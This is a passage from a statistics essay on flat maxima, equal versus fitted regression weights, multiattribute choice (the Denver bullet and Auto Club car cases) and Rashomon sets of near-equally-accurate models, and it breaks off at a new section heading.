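Wainer's figure for the expected loss is half the correct value. The error in each weight is uniformly distributed between −0.25 and 0.25, so the average squared error is 0.25²/3, or 1/48, and the expected loss with k uncorrelated inputs is k/48. Wainer integrated the squared error over the interval but left out the probability density, which is 2 on an interval of width 0.5. His one-input example has the same mistake. If the weight is uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1 and the best value is 0.9,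 the expected loss is 0.0033, five times the printed 0.00067.

James Laughlin published a correction in 1978. Connolly reports that Laughlin found the factor of two, and that Pruzek and Frederick argued the same year that the theorem was much less general than Wainer had claimed. Wainer also replied that year, but Connolly describes him as "essentially unmoved" from the view that equal weights are almost always good enough.

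If the weights vary independently of one another, Wainer's assumptions imply an expected loss of k/48 whatever the correlations among the inputs. In the loss formula, each correlation multiplies the product of two weight errors, and these products average zero because the errors are independent and average zero. Wainer's further claim that the loss must be smaller if the inputs are correlated therefore does not follow.

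There is a version of his remark that holds. Suppose the analyst uses the average of the best weights instead of a fixed 0.5, and every pair of inputs has the same correlation r. The errors then add up to zero, and the expected loss is

(k − 1)(1 − r) / 48

Overlap reduces the loss in this case because the overall level is correct and the remaining errors only move weight between similar inputs.

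A more serious problem is that the assumptions are rarely compatible. When inputs are uncorrelated, the variance they explain is the sum of their squared weights. Weights drawn evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 have an average square of 0.27, so four such inputs would explain 108 per cent of the variance on average. Rozeboom showed that the assumptions can hold for at most three inputs if the weights average 0.5. Positive correlations make this worse, and even with three inputs the average variance explained exceeds 100 per cent once each pair correlates more than 0.125.

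Wainer's conclusion holds up better than his theorem. Suppose the weights are scaled down as inputs are added, but still range from half to one and a half times their average. If the inputs are uncorrelated, equal weights then explain about one thirteenth less variance than the best weights, however many inputs there are. If the best weights explain 30 per cent of the variance, equal weights explain nearly 28 per cent, which is a modest loss for many purposes.

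The result still depends heavily on the range of weights, which excludes weights near zero and weights with the opposite sign. Wainer defended these exclusions by saying analysts should discard inputs with very small weights and inputs whose direction they don't know. An analyst who can do this reliably has already made some of the most important decisions about the model. In the worst case for equal weights in Ayres's simulation, two of the four optimal weights were negative.

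Rozeboom replaced the theorem with a more general approximation. He measured how uneven the weights are by v, their standard deviation divided by their mean, and he measured how well the inputs hang together by α, a statistic from test theory that rises with the number of inputs and their average correlation. The squared correlation between the weighted sum and the equally weighted sum is then about

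1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

With 20 inputs and v² of 0.5, this gives 0.92 if the inputs' average correlation is 0.2 and 0.97 if it is 0.4. Even quite uneven weights change such a sum little.

The approximation can fail if the inputs fall into groups. For example, ten verbal tests and ten mathematics tests might correlate 0.6 within each subject and 0.2 between subjects. If the verbal tests get a weight of 1.5 and the mathematics tests 0.5, the formula gives a squared correlation of 0.98 between the weighted sum and the equally weighted sum, but the true value is 0.88. The differences in weight do not cancel because they follow the division between subjects. Rozeboom's conclusion was narrower than Wainer's: "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort". This leaves open whether the choice between a weight of 1 and a weight of 3 matters.

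### Fungible weights

Models in the near-tie set can differ in loss, but models with different weights can also have exactly the same loss. In *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, Waller (2008) pointed out that in a regression with three or more inputs, every set of weights other than the best is one of infinitely many with the same squared error and R squared. He called such weights fungible.

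Fungible weights lie on the surface of the ellipsoid because they all have the same squared error. Requiring the same R squared as well removes one more dimension. With two inputs, this leaves only two points, one on either side of the best weights. With three, it leaves a closed loop of infinitely many points.

The documentation for Waller's software, *Generate Fungible Regression Weights*, includes a three-input example. The inputs correlate 0.56, 0.77 and 0.73 with one another, and 0.39, 0.34 and 0.38 with the outcome. The table gives the best weights for these correlations and two alternative sets that explain one percentage point less of the variance in the outcome.

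| | First input | Second input | Third input | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 17.6% |
| First alternative | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 16.6% |
| Second alternative | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.09 | 16.6% |

The third input's weight is the smallest in the best vector, by far the largest in the first alternative, and negative in the second. Across the class, the first weight ranges from 0.08 to 0.37, the second from −0.01 to 0.27, and the third from −0.09 to 0.27. At this tolerance, the first weight is positive, but the signs of the other two and any ranking of the weights are uncertain.

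When there are many inputs, an analyst can't inspect the whole class, so Waller and Jones (2009), in *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights*, look for the members that differ most and least from the best weights. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. In the three-input example, the lowest cosine is about 0.69, an angle of 46 degrees, and the first alternative in the table is almost exactly there. Waller and Jones applied the method to a published regression of executive pay.

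The cosine is a good general warning, but it doesn't test any particular claim. Someone who wants to know whether the third input has a positive effect on the predictions should look for the fungible weights that make that input's weight as low as possible. In this example, those are the weights of the second alternative, which looks less troubling than the first by Waller and Jones's measure because its cosine with the best weights is higher, at 0.84.

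### Flatness and sampling error

All these calculations take the best weights as known. In practice, analysts estimate them from a sample, and the estimates vary from one sample to another. *Lecture 18*, from a regression course at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the standard result for this variation when the model is correct and its errors are normally distributed. The variances and covariances of the estimates depend on the amount of noise and on the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs, whose entries grow in proportion to the number of cases. For the two inputs that correlate 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about

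√((1 − 0.608) / (n × 0.19))

which is 0.14 with 100 cases and 0.014 with 10,000. In the larger sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for a best weight of 0.40 would run from about 0.37 to 0.43. The near-tie set doesn't shrink. A loss of one percentage point still allows each weight to be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.63, because the number of cases does not appear in the loss formula.

With 100 cases, an analyst would not normally be able to reject the weights 0.62 and 0.18 at the 5 per cent level. With 10,000 cases, the evidence that they are not the best weights would be overwhelming. But sample size doesn't change how well these weights predict new cases, which would be about one percentage point worse than the best weights in either situation.

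Overlap between inputs affects both kinds of uncertainty, which is one reason people confuse them. In a large sample, the 95 per cent confidence region for two weights is an ellipse with the same shape as the near-tie set. It contains the weights whose loss is less than about 6(1 − R²)/n, so in the example it coincides with the one-point near-tie set at roughly 235 cases. The region shrinks as the sample grows, so a smaller sample leaves some weights that would predict noticeably worse compatible with the data, while a larger one rules out some that would predict almost as well.

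Pek, Chalmers and Monette (2016), in *On the Relationship Between Confidence Sets and Exchangeable Weights in Multiple Linear Regression*, set out how confidence sets and exchangeable weights are mathematically related. Exchangeable weights are alternative weights that fit about equally well. They measure uncertainty in interpreting the weights, while confidence sets measure uncertainty in estimating them. The paper illustrates both with regressions on caregivers' personal growth after trauma and on graduate students' grades, and recommends that researchers consider both.

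The two sets also require different choices. Researchers usually use a 95 per cent confidence level, but there is no similar convention for how much accuracy to give up. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards left the definition of flatness to the reader's intuition, and noted that a 1 per cent loss can be a large sum if the stakes are high enough. A tolerance of one percentage point might be reasonable for predicting grades but far too generous for pricing a large portfolio of loans.

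Wainer based his argument for equal weights on flatness, meaning that predictions get only slightly worse as weights move away from their best values. He assumed that the analyst already knew the best weights, and he disagreed with Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who did not support equal weights when a large sample could show that the true weights were unequal. Wainer's position is stronger for prediction whenever the loss is small, because evidence that two weights differ doesn't show that the difference affects predictions much. The large sample matters when the goal is to learn whether the weights differ.

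### McNeil, Lunneborg and the meaning of a weight

Two educational researchers argued about whether anyone should interpret regression weights at all. In *The Case Against Interpreting Regression Weights*, McNeil (1990) objected to treating the input with the largest weight as the most important one. One of his reasons was that weights change from sample to sample, a problem already known as "bouncing betas". He also argued that when two inputs are perfectly correlated, one might get all the weight and the other none by "the luck of the draw". He warned that weights from observed data don't show what would happen if someone changed an input.

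In *A Case for Interpreting Regression Weights*, Lunneborg (1992) replied that a weight is a rate of change, and that researchers need to know how large it is. His main example was the extra annual income associated with one more year of education. A confidence interval from −$10 to $8 would show that education makes almost no difference to expected income. An interval from $10 to $10,000 would exclude zero but leave the size of the difference almost completely uncertain. A narrow interval around $5,000 would be informative. Lunneborg thought that in each case the researcher learns more from the interval than from a test of whether the weight is zero.

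Lunneborg's reply is a good answer to the problem of bouncing betas. If the weights vary because the sample is small, the interval will be wide, and collecting more data will narrow it. But Lunneborg took McNeil's case to rest largely on this sampling variation, and his reply is much weaker against the argument about correlated inputs. More data can't determine how to divide the weight between perfectly correlated inputs. When the correlation is 0.9, other divisions will still predict almost as well as the best one, however much data is collected.

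Lunneborg distinguished the extra income associated with a year of education among everyone from the extra income among people whose parents earned the same amount. These are different comparisons, and neither gives the "right" weight for education. In the two-input example, the first input has a weight of 0.76 on its own and 0.40 when the second input is held fixed. With 10,000 cases, a researcher could estimate both weights precisely. The narrow interval around 0.40 would support a claim about the second comparison, but it would not show that a model must give the first input a weight close to 0.40 to predict well.

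He also accepted that interpretation becomes "at best, problematic" in models with 100 or 200 overlapping inputs. The value head of the reward model in Nadaf's study has 4,096 inputs, but how far its weights can move depends on how much those inputs overlap.

In *Response to Lunneborg* (1992), McNeil said that his original target had been relative importance, which Lunneborg had not discussed. He would interpret weights only if R squared was close to 1 and the researcher had manipulated the inputs. In his fictitious example, a straight line fitted to income and education predicts well up to about 11 years of education and badly after that, because the true relationship levels off and differs between men and women.

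A high R squared would help with that problem and reduce sampling error, but it would not remove flatness. Suppose two inputs correlate 0.9 and completely determine the outcome, with equal weights of 0.51. A model with weights of 0.74 and 0.29 would still explain 99 per cent of the variance. An analyst with error-free data could identify the true weights exactly, but someone who saw only this model and its fit could easily conclude that the first input mattered two and a half times as much as the second.

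McNeil's other condition helps more. A researcher who assigns the two inputs independently makes them uncorrelated, so shifting weight from one to the other quickly worsens prediction. At a loss of one percentage point, the shift can be only 0.07, compared with 0.22 when the inputs correlate 0.9. The experiment also provides evidence about what happens when someone changes an input, which a regression on observed data may not. McNeil warned that people might respond differently to years of education that researchers assigned them than to years they chose themselves, so weights from such an experiment need not apply to ordinary life.

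## When the weights matter: choosing among options that trade off

Analysts judge a regression by how well it scores all the cases, but someone buying a car only needs to identify the best one. In 1978 the psychologist Gary McClelland argued in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* that this difference undermines the use of equal weights in decisions. He accepted the results of Wainer and others about regression, but thought researchers were wrong to apply them to choices.

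One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A model with positive weights never picks a dominated option, so the weights can only affect the choice among the remaining options, which economists call the Pareto frontier.

Removing the dominated options changes how the attributes are related. Among all applicants to graduate school, test scores and college grades tend to rise together. An applicant with a test score of 700 and grades of 3.8 dominates one with 400 and 2.5, so a committee doesn't need a model to choose between them. The hard cases are applicants with high scores and low grades, or the reverse. If the committee crosses out every dominated applicant, each remaining applicant who is better than another on one attribute is worse on the other, so ranking them by test score gives the exact reverse of ranking them by grades.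 In other decisions, such as choosing between cheap and fast ways to get to work, the attributes conflict even before any options are removed.

### Equal weights when attributes conflict

In many decisions there is no outcome to fit, so McClelland compared estimated weights with "true" weights, meaning those that express what the decision-maker actually values. Suppose there are two standardised attributes that correlate r, and their true weights are w and 1 − w. The correlation between the true scores and the scores from equal weights is then

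√((1 + r) / 2) / √(1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r))

If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the attributes are uncorrelated, equal-weight scores correlate 0.89 with the true scores, so equal weights do well even though one attribute matters three times as much as the other. If the attributes correlate −0.93, the correlation between the two sets of scores falls to about 0.35, and equal weights account for about 12 per cent of the variance in the true scores.

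The true score equals half the sum of the two attributes plus a quarter of their difference. When the attributes correlate −0.93, a high value on one nearly always comes with a low value on the other, so the sum hardly varies across options. Almost all the variation in the true score therefore comes from the difference, which equal weights ignore. In the regressions with overlapping inputs, by contrast, the sum varied far more than the difference.

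McClelland took the figure of −0.93 from an idealised frontier. He scaled each attribute from 0 to 1 and considered options on the curve

x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1

where a higher value of a means a milder trade-off. When a is 1 the frontier is a straight line, and every gain on one attribute costs an equal amount of the other. When a is 2 it is a quarter of a circle, and when a is 8 it bulges so far outwards that one option scores 0.92 on both attributes. The correlations for these three curves are −1, −0.93 and −0.73. He argued that most practical problems lie within this range, because an option that is nearly best on everything leaves little to decide. The exact figures depend on how the options are spread along the curve. Spacing them evenly along the circle gives −0.92, and equal weights then account for about 15 per cent of the variance.

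A negative correlation alone doesn't show that the weights matter much. Suppose there are only two finalists, and one scores 0.90 and 0.91 on the two attributes while the other scores 0.91 and 0.90. The attributes correlate −1, yet a buyer who picks the wrong finalist loses almost nothing. McClelland therefore preferred a second measure, the true value of the option that the estimated weights select divided by the true value of the best option available.

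### How much value the wrong weights lose

On the circular frontier with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best option scores 0.95 on the first attribute and 0.32 on the second, for a value of 0.79. Choosing with equal weights gives an option that scores 0.71 on both attributes and has a true value of 0.71, about 90 per cent of the maximum. Choosing with the weights reversed gives an option that scores 0.32 and 0.95 and has a true value of only 0.47, 40 per cent below the maximum.

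The same calculation gives very different results on other frontiers. The table shows the share of the attainable value that several weight estimates achieve when the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

| Frontier | Equal weights | All weight on the first attribute | Weights of ⅔ and ⅓ | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe trade-off (a = 1.1) | 71% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Moderate trade-off (a = 2) | 89% | 95% | 99% | 60% |
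| Mild trade-off (a = 8) | 98% | 80% | 100% | 92% |

When the trade-off is mild, equal weights do very well, and ignoring an attribute loses the most value. But when the trade-off is severe, the frontier is nearly straight and the best option is close to one end. Equal weights lead to the compromise in the middle, which is the wrong choice for almost anyone with a clear preference. Even if the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, equal weights secure only 89 per cent of the attainable value on this frontier.

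The circular frontier still has something like a flat maximum. The share of value secured there is the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, the same quantity that Waller and Jones used to compare regression weights. A cosine stays close to 1 for small angles, so small errors in the weights lose little value. McClelland found that if an attribute's true weight is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 secures at least 95 per cent of the value. Overlap between inputs makes large errors harmless in prediction, but not here, because the cosine depends only on the weights.

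The acceptable loss depends on the decision. McClelland thought that a loss of 5 per cent could be too much where health or safety was at stake, while a loss of 20 per cent might not matter if the attributes were badly measured.

### The Denver bullets

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard handgun bullet with a hollow-point one, which they said was better at stopping a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published an account of the case in 1976, treated values and ballistics as separate questions. They asked policymakers which qualities of a bullet mattered and had ballistics experts rate 80 bullets on those qualities.

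McClelland reanalysed the ratings using two qualities: stopping effectiveness, the probability that a man shot in the torso could not return fire, and low risk of death, based on the probability that he would die within two weeks. The correlation between the two was −0.98. Whatever positive weights they were given, only three of the 80 bullets could come first. With each quality scaled from 0 to 1, those three bullets had (effectiveness, low risk) scores of (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0).

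Dawes counted eight bullets on the Pareto frontier. The two counts are compatible because a bullet can be on the frontier even if no linear score would ever select it. This happens when no other bullet dominates it but it falls below the straight line joining two of its neighbours on a graph of the two qualities. One of those neighbours then scores higher whatever the weights, though someone with more complicated preferences might reasonably want the bullet between them.

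With so few candidates, the test that McClelland recommended for any set of options is easy to carry out. The analyst removes the dominated options, lists the plausible true weights, and finds the best option and its value under each. The analyst then lists the weights that someone might use by mistake and finds the option each would lead them to choose. Finally, the analyst values that option by the true weights and divides by the best value attainable. For the bullets, this gives the following shares.

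| True weight on effectiveness | Lowest-risk bullet | Middle bullet | Most effective bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 100% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 38% | 100% |

A model selects the lowest-risk bullet if the weight on effectiveness is below 0.33, the most effective one if it is above 0.54, and the middle one in between. Equal weights select the middle bullet, which gives someone whose true weight on effectiveness is 0.7 only 65 per cent of the attainable value. As the table shows, the choice changes only at the two thresholds, so moving the weight from 0.35 to 0.53 has no effect, but moving it from 0.53 to 0.55 changes which bullet the police carry.

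Dawes presented the same decision as a success for equal weights. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The bullet chosen this way had greater stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause injury. The City Council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it. Dawes acknowledged in a footnote that "any weighting rule whatsoever would have chosen one of these eight" bullets on the frontier.

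The two accounts address different questions. The new bullet was better than the old one on both qualities, so anyone who valued both should have welcomed the change, whatever weights they gave them. Ending a deadlock with such an improvement is an achievement, due mostly to the choice of qualities and the experts' ratings. Whether the new bullet was the best of the 80 depends on the weights, and Dawes's evidence cannot settle that. He reports that it was also less injurious than the hollow-point the police had recommended, but he does not report that it was as effective.

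McClelland's figure of 65 per cent is also limited, because it is the loss to a hypothetical person with a weight of 0.7, and a city whose policymakers disagree has no single set of true weights. The table does show that the compromise favoured some policymakers over others. The middle bullet gives someone with a weight of 0.2 on effectiveness 93 per cent of what they could have had, and someone with a weight of 0.9 only 38 per cent.

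The result of equal weighting also depends on how people count the attributes. The policymakers had named three: stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders. According to Dawes, the last two were almost perfectly confounded. Equal weights on all three would give effectiveness about a third of the total weight, instead of the half it would get if those two counted as one. McClelland's calculation switches from the middle bullet to the lowest-risk one when the weight on effectiveness falls to almost exactly a third.

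### The Auto Club's cars

*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) gives a larger example. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars on eleven attributes to find the best design for ordinary motorists. Its engineers and members gave fuel economy the most weight, 20 points out of 88, and a small turning circle the least, 3 points. Several attributes conflicted. Cars with good fuel economy tended to have worse acceleration, noisier interiors and less protection in a crash.

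The Volvo 164E was the best car by the club's weights, with 68 points. When Newman weighted the eleven attributes equally, the BMW 530i came first. The BMW scores 59 by the club's weights, so using equal weights would have lost the club 13 per cent of the attainable value.

The two scoring systems nevertheless agree closely across the whole list. Their totals in Newman's tables correlate at about 0.92, which would be an excellent result in a prediction contest. The eight cars with the highest equal-weight totals are all among the club's top nine. A company buying eight different cars could therefore use equal weights and lose almost nothing, but a buyer who used them to choose the single best car would get one that the club ranks joint eighth.

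This helps to settle a disagreement about whether correlation is the right measure. Dawes defended it by arguing that a university wants to fill a certain number of places with the best applicants, which requires a good ranking. That is reasonable when there are many places. The second-best applicant may be worse than the best one on every attribute and still deserve admission, so dominated options remain serious candidates, and attributes can remain positively correlated among those candidates. The defence is weaker when choosing a single bullet or airport site, which Dawes also mentions, because the correlation over the whole list can be high even if the top-ranked option is not the best one.

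The loss of 13 per cent comes from comparing 59 with 68 on a scale that starts at zero, but the worst of the 24 cars scored 44. Measured from the worst car to the best, the equal-weight choice gives up 38 per cent of the available range. Equal weights put the BMW ahead of the Volvo by only 87 to 86, so a slight change in the weights would have reversed the order and removed the loss. The example therefore shows that equal weights can lead to a worse choice, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

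The club had also left price out of its attributes. When Newman ranks the cars by price per point, the Volkswagen Rabbit comes first, the Volvo twentieth and the BMW twenty-second. Leaving out one attribute that buyers care about changed the result far more than replacing the club's weights with equal ones.

### Why the order of the weights is often enough

Precise weights take a long time to obtain. Newman mentions that Keeney needed eight hours to assess one person's preferences over eleven attributes of energy policy. Ranking the attributes is much faster, and McClelland suggested that the ranking may be enough for most decisions. He assigns a weight of k to the most important of k attributes, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to 1, then divides each weight by the total. With two attributes, the weights are two thirds and one third.

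Newman applied weights from 11 down to 1 to the cars, and the Volvo came first again, so the loss disappeared. For the bullets, rank weights give at least 88 per cent of the attainable value whenever the weights are in the right order.

This follows from the geometry of the circular frontier. Weights of two thirds and one third lie between equal weights and putting all the weight on the first attribute. If the first attribute is more important, the true weights lie in the same range, at most 27 degrees away. The share of value secured is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, so it can't fall below 89 per cent. If the order is wrong, this minimum doesn't hold, and a decision-maker who cares only about the second attribute may lose most of the value.

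On a nearly straight frontier, correctly ordered weights work well for a different reason. They select an option near the end of the frontier where the more important attribute is best. If that attribute matters much more than the other, this is the right choice. If the two matter almost equally, all the options are worth about the same.

With more attributes, the ranking leaves more room for error. Conflict is also harder to recognise, because it can be spread over many pairs. If every pair of k attributes has the same correlation, it cannot be below −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two attributes but only −0.14 for eight. Correlations that look negligible can therefore reflect the most severe trade-offs possible. McClelland's simulated frontiers came close to this limit whatever the shape of the curve. In another of his examples, a Massachusetts school board had to divide a fixed budget among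 four programmes. Across the six plans it considered, the average correlation was −0.33, the limit for four attributes. If the value of each programme rises in proportion to its funding, equal weights give all six plans the same score.

Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2005), in *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, tested how much information about the attributes a shopper needs. For each of several conditions, they simulated 1,000 choices among 21 products with six attributes. When the attributes correlated negatively, about 95 per cent of the products were non-dominated, so removing dominated products hardly narrowed the choice. If the attributes differed in importance, a shopper who looked only at the most important one still came within 10 per cent of the best possible value. If all six were equally important, the shopper had to consider five of them to do as well.

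The first of these results depends on how unequal the weights were. Fasolo and colleagues used rank-order-centroid weights, which are the average of all the sets of weights that fit a given ranking. The formula for the weight of the attribute ranked j out of n is

(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

For six attributes, this gives weights of about 0.41, 0.24, 0.16, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03. The first attribute has two fifths of the total weight and nearly fifteen times as much as the last, which helps explain why using it alone often leads to a good choice. A shopper with the same ranking but flatter weights would need to look at more attributes.

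The simulation also limits McClelland's argument. When every pair of attributes correlated 0.5, about 7 of the 21 products were still non-dominated, and any choice among those 7 involved trade-offs. Yet one or two attributes were again enough to come within 10 per cent of the best value, even when all six were equally important. The products at the top were good on most attributes, so the trade-offs between them were small. Weights matter when the leading options differ greatly, and non-dominated options don't always do so. An average correlation near zero doesn't rule out a large proportion of non-dominated options. In a set of real digital cameras from a shopping website, large positive and negative correlations cancelled out, but the proportion of non-dominated cameras was close to that in the negative condition.

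### Using fitted weights to choose

Rank weights work only if someone knows the correct order, and a regression may not reveal it. In Waller's three-input example, the weakest input in one model was the strongest in another that explained one percentage point less of the variance. An analyst who treated the two models as interchangeable could choose very different options depending on which one they used.

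For the two inputs that correlate 0.9, the best weights were equal, but dropping the second input reduced accuracy only slightly. Suppose that equal weights correctly describe the value of two attributes, and that someone has to choose from a circular frontier, where more of one attribute means less of the other. Someone using the model without the second input would choose the option with the most of the first attribute and none of the second, which is worth 71 per cent as much as the best option.

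This was hard to see in the data used to fit the model, because few cases were high on one input and low on the other. A choice among non-dominated options consists mainly of such cases. Training a chatbot to raise its score from a reward model is also a form of selection, and it can produce responses in which qualities that went together in the original comparisons no longer do. The weights on those qualities may have hardly affected how well the reward model predicted people's choices, but they can then determine which responses the chatbot learns to give.

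## Listing the models that fit almost equally well

For a linear model judged by squared error, a formula gives every set of weights that predicts almost as well as the best, and these sets fill an ellipsoid. Most other kinds of model have no such formula. A decision tree, for example, predicts from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and two trees with different questions can be equally accurate. Researchers therefore search for models that predict almost as well as the best, list as many as they can, and check whether a claim about an input holds for all of them.

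According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), Breiman's concern when he described the Rashomon effect in 2001 was that it is unclear which competing explanation to prefer. The problem arises easily when there are many inputs. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 available inputs for a regression, and many of the resulting models may fit about as well as the best one.

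### Choosing the tolerance

Suppose L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model in some class, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The near-tie set with tolerance ε contains every model f in the class for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) says the tolerance can be a fixed amount or a percentage of the best model's error, and describes 5 per cent as a common choice. A percentage allows less additional error on easy problems, where the best model's error is low. With a 5 per cent tolerance, the limit is 0.21 if the best error is 0.20, and 0.021 if it is 0.02.

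The same percentage can also admit very different numbers of models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lists trees in order, starting with the best. It scores each tree by the share of cases it misclassifies plus a penalty for each leaf, an end point where the tree makes a prediction. The table shows how far above the best (lowest) score an analyst must set the cutoff to collect a given number of trees. Each tree applies at most four tests to any case, and each leaf adds as much to the score as misclassifying 1 per cent of the cases.

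| Dataset | 10 trees | 10,000 trees | 1,000,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| tic-tac-toe | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| spect | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| bank | 8% | 23% | 32% |
| hypothyroid | 16% | 39% | 58% |

A tolerance of 5 per cent therefore gives about 10,000 trees on the tic-tac-toe data and fewer than ten on the hypothyroid data. Whether 5 per cent is the right tolerance depends on how much accuracy the user would give up, not on these counts.

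In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject and proposed a definition that covers several measures of performance and compares models in pairs. But pairwise comparison doesn't always produce a single set. If models tie when their errors are within one percentage point, a model with an error of 10.8 per cent ties with one at 10.0 and one at 11.6, but those two don't tie with each other. The analyst still needs a reference model, usually the best one, to define the set.

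Sampling error complicates the choice further, because a model that nearly ties in the whole population may do worse in a particular sample. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* includes a proof of how much extra tolerance is enough to avoid losing such models. If errors count as 0 or 1, the population's near-tie set contains at most C models, and the sample has n cases, then adding

√(ln(C/δ) / (2n))

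keeps all of them with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a million models, 10,000 cases and a probability of 90 per cent, the addition is 2.8 percentage points. That is larger than many of the tolerances people use, although it is a worst-case figure. The proof also requires a further allowance if the search penalises complicated models, since the penalty could exclude a large tree that predicts well.

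### Measuring importance across the set

In his 2001 work on random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, Breiman measured the importance of an input by shuffling its values. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici extended this from single models to whole classes of them in *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019), which Apicella and colleagues credit with introducing the formal near-tie set. The procedure has four steps:

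1. Take one model from the near-tie set and record its error.
2. Shuffle the values of one input among the cases, so that each case gets a value from a random other case, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered data without refitting it, and record how much its error rises. Repeat the shuffle several times and take the average.
4. Do the same for every other model in the set, and report the smallest and largest rises.

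The two inputs from the discussion of flat maxima, which correlate 0.9 with each other and have best weights of 0.40 each, show what this adds. The table gives the expected rise in mean squared error from shuffling each input, for an outcome with a variance of 1.

| Weights | Variance explained | Rise from shuffling the first input | Rise from shuffling the second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.40 | 60.8% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
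| 0.62 and 0.18 | 59.8% | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 0.18 and 0.62 | 59.8% | 0.07 | 0.74 |

Examining only the best model would give an importance of 0.32 for each input. Across all models within one percentage point of the best, each input's importance ranges from about 0.07 to 0.75.

If the smallest rise in the range is large, every near-best model in the class relies on the input. If the largest rise is close to zero, none of them relies on it much. A range as wide as the one here means that a near-best model can rely on the input heavily or hardly at all.

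In this set, a model that relies little on one input relies heavily on the other. Giving each input a separate range hides this and suggests that a good model might neglect both. Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin addressed this problem in 2020 with the variable importance cloud, which represents each model as a point whose coordinates are the importances of all the inputs. In the example, the points would run from the top left of a graph to the bottom right. Comparing inputs within each model can also show that one input is more important than another in every near-best model, even when their ranges overlap.

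An input's measured importance also depends on how the analyst removes it. In the best model above, shuffling the first input raises the error by 0.32, while deleting its term from the formula raises it by 0.16. Dropping the input and refitting the model raises the error by only 0.03, because the second input can mostly replace it. Shuffling measures how much a particular model uses an input, but it also creates cases that are high on one input and low on the other, which the original data rarely contain. Refitting measures how much worse the analyst would predict without the input. Studies of near-tie sets use all three methods, so their importance figures aren't directly comparable.

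### Rankings from one tree and from thousands

Arslan and colleagues tested how many models an analyst needs before the ranking of inputs becomes stable. They drew 20 random resamples of each of 29 datasets. To measure an input's importance, they left it out, searched for the best trees again and recorded how much the scores got worse. They did this for the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000, and compared the rankings from the first two with the ranking from the best 10,000.

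They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of inputs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. They also compared the five highest-ranked inputs using what they call a Jaccard index, but the published values appear to be the share of the five inputs that the two lists have in common. The table gives this share as a count.

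| Dataset | Tau, best tree | Tau, best 100 trees | Shared top five, best tree | Shared top five, best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | −0.22 | 0.64 | 2 | 5 |
| anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 | 4 | 5 |
| HTRU2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3 | 5 |
| hepatitis | 0.43 | 0.62 | 1 | 2 |
| diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 5 |

On the bank data, the single best tree put more pairs of inputs in the opposite order to the 10,000 trees than in the same order. With 100 trees, about four in five pairs were in the same order. Tau reached 0.7 on only five of the 29 datasets with the single best tree, and on 17 with 100 trees. The top five inputs were steadier, with at least four of them matching on 19 datasets with one tree and on 26 with 100.

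The small size of the trees causes part of the disagreement. A tree that applies at most four tests to any case contains at most 15 tests, and the anneal data have 44 inputs. Leaving out an input that the best tree doesn't use has no effect on that tree, so at least 29 inputs tie with an importance of zero, and the tree can't rank them against each other. If the tree uses fewer than five inputs, the ties extend into its top five. A tree can therefore identify most of the leading inputs and still produce a nearly useless full ranking.

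The ranking from 10,000 trees is also not the true ranking. On the bank data, collecting 10,000 trees means accepting scores up to 23 per cent worse than the best, and few people would call such trees tied. The best 100 stay within 13 per cent. The study shows that 100 trees often give much the same ranking as 10,000 with much less computing, but it doesn't show that either ranking is right.

A long list of near-ties also lets developers choose a model by a standard other than accuracy. Using the Compas data on reoffending, Arslan and colleagues looked for trees that correctly identify a similar share of the people in each of two groups who have the predicted outcome. Giving up half a percentage point of accuracy reduced the gap between the groups from 7 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Ganesh and colleagues warn that developers can use the same kind of search to find a model that passes a fairness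 test or has reassuring explanations without meeting the aim behind the test. Someone who reads the weights of a published model therefore needs to know how its developers chose it, since they may have picked it from thousands of near-ties partly because of those weights.

### An input that stands in for another

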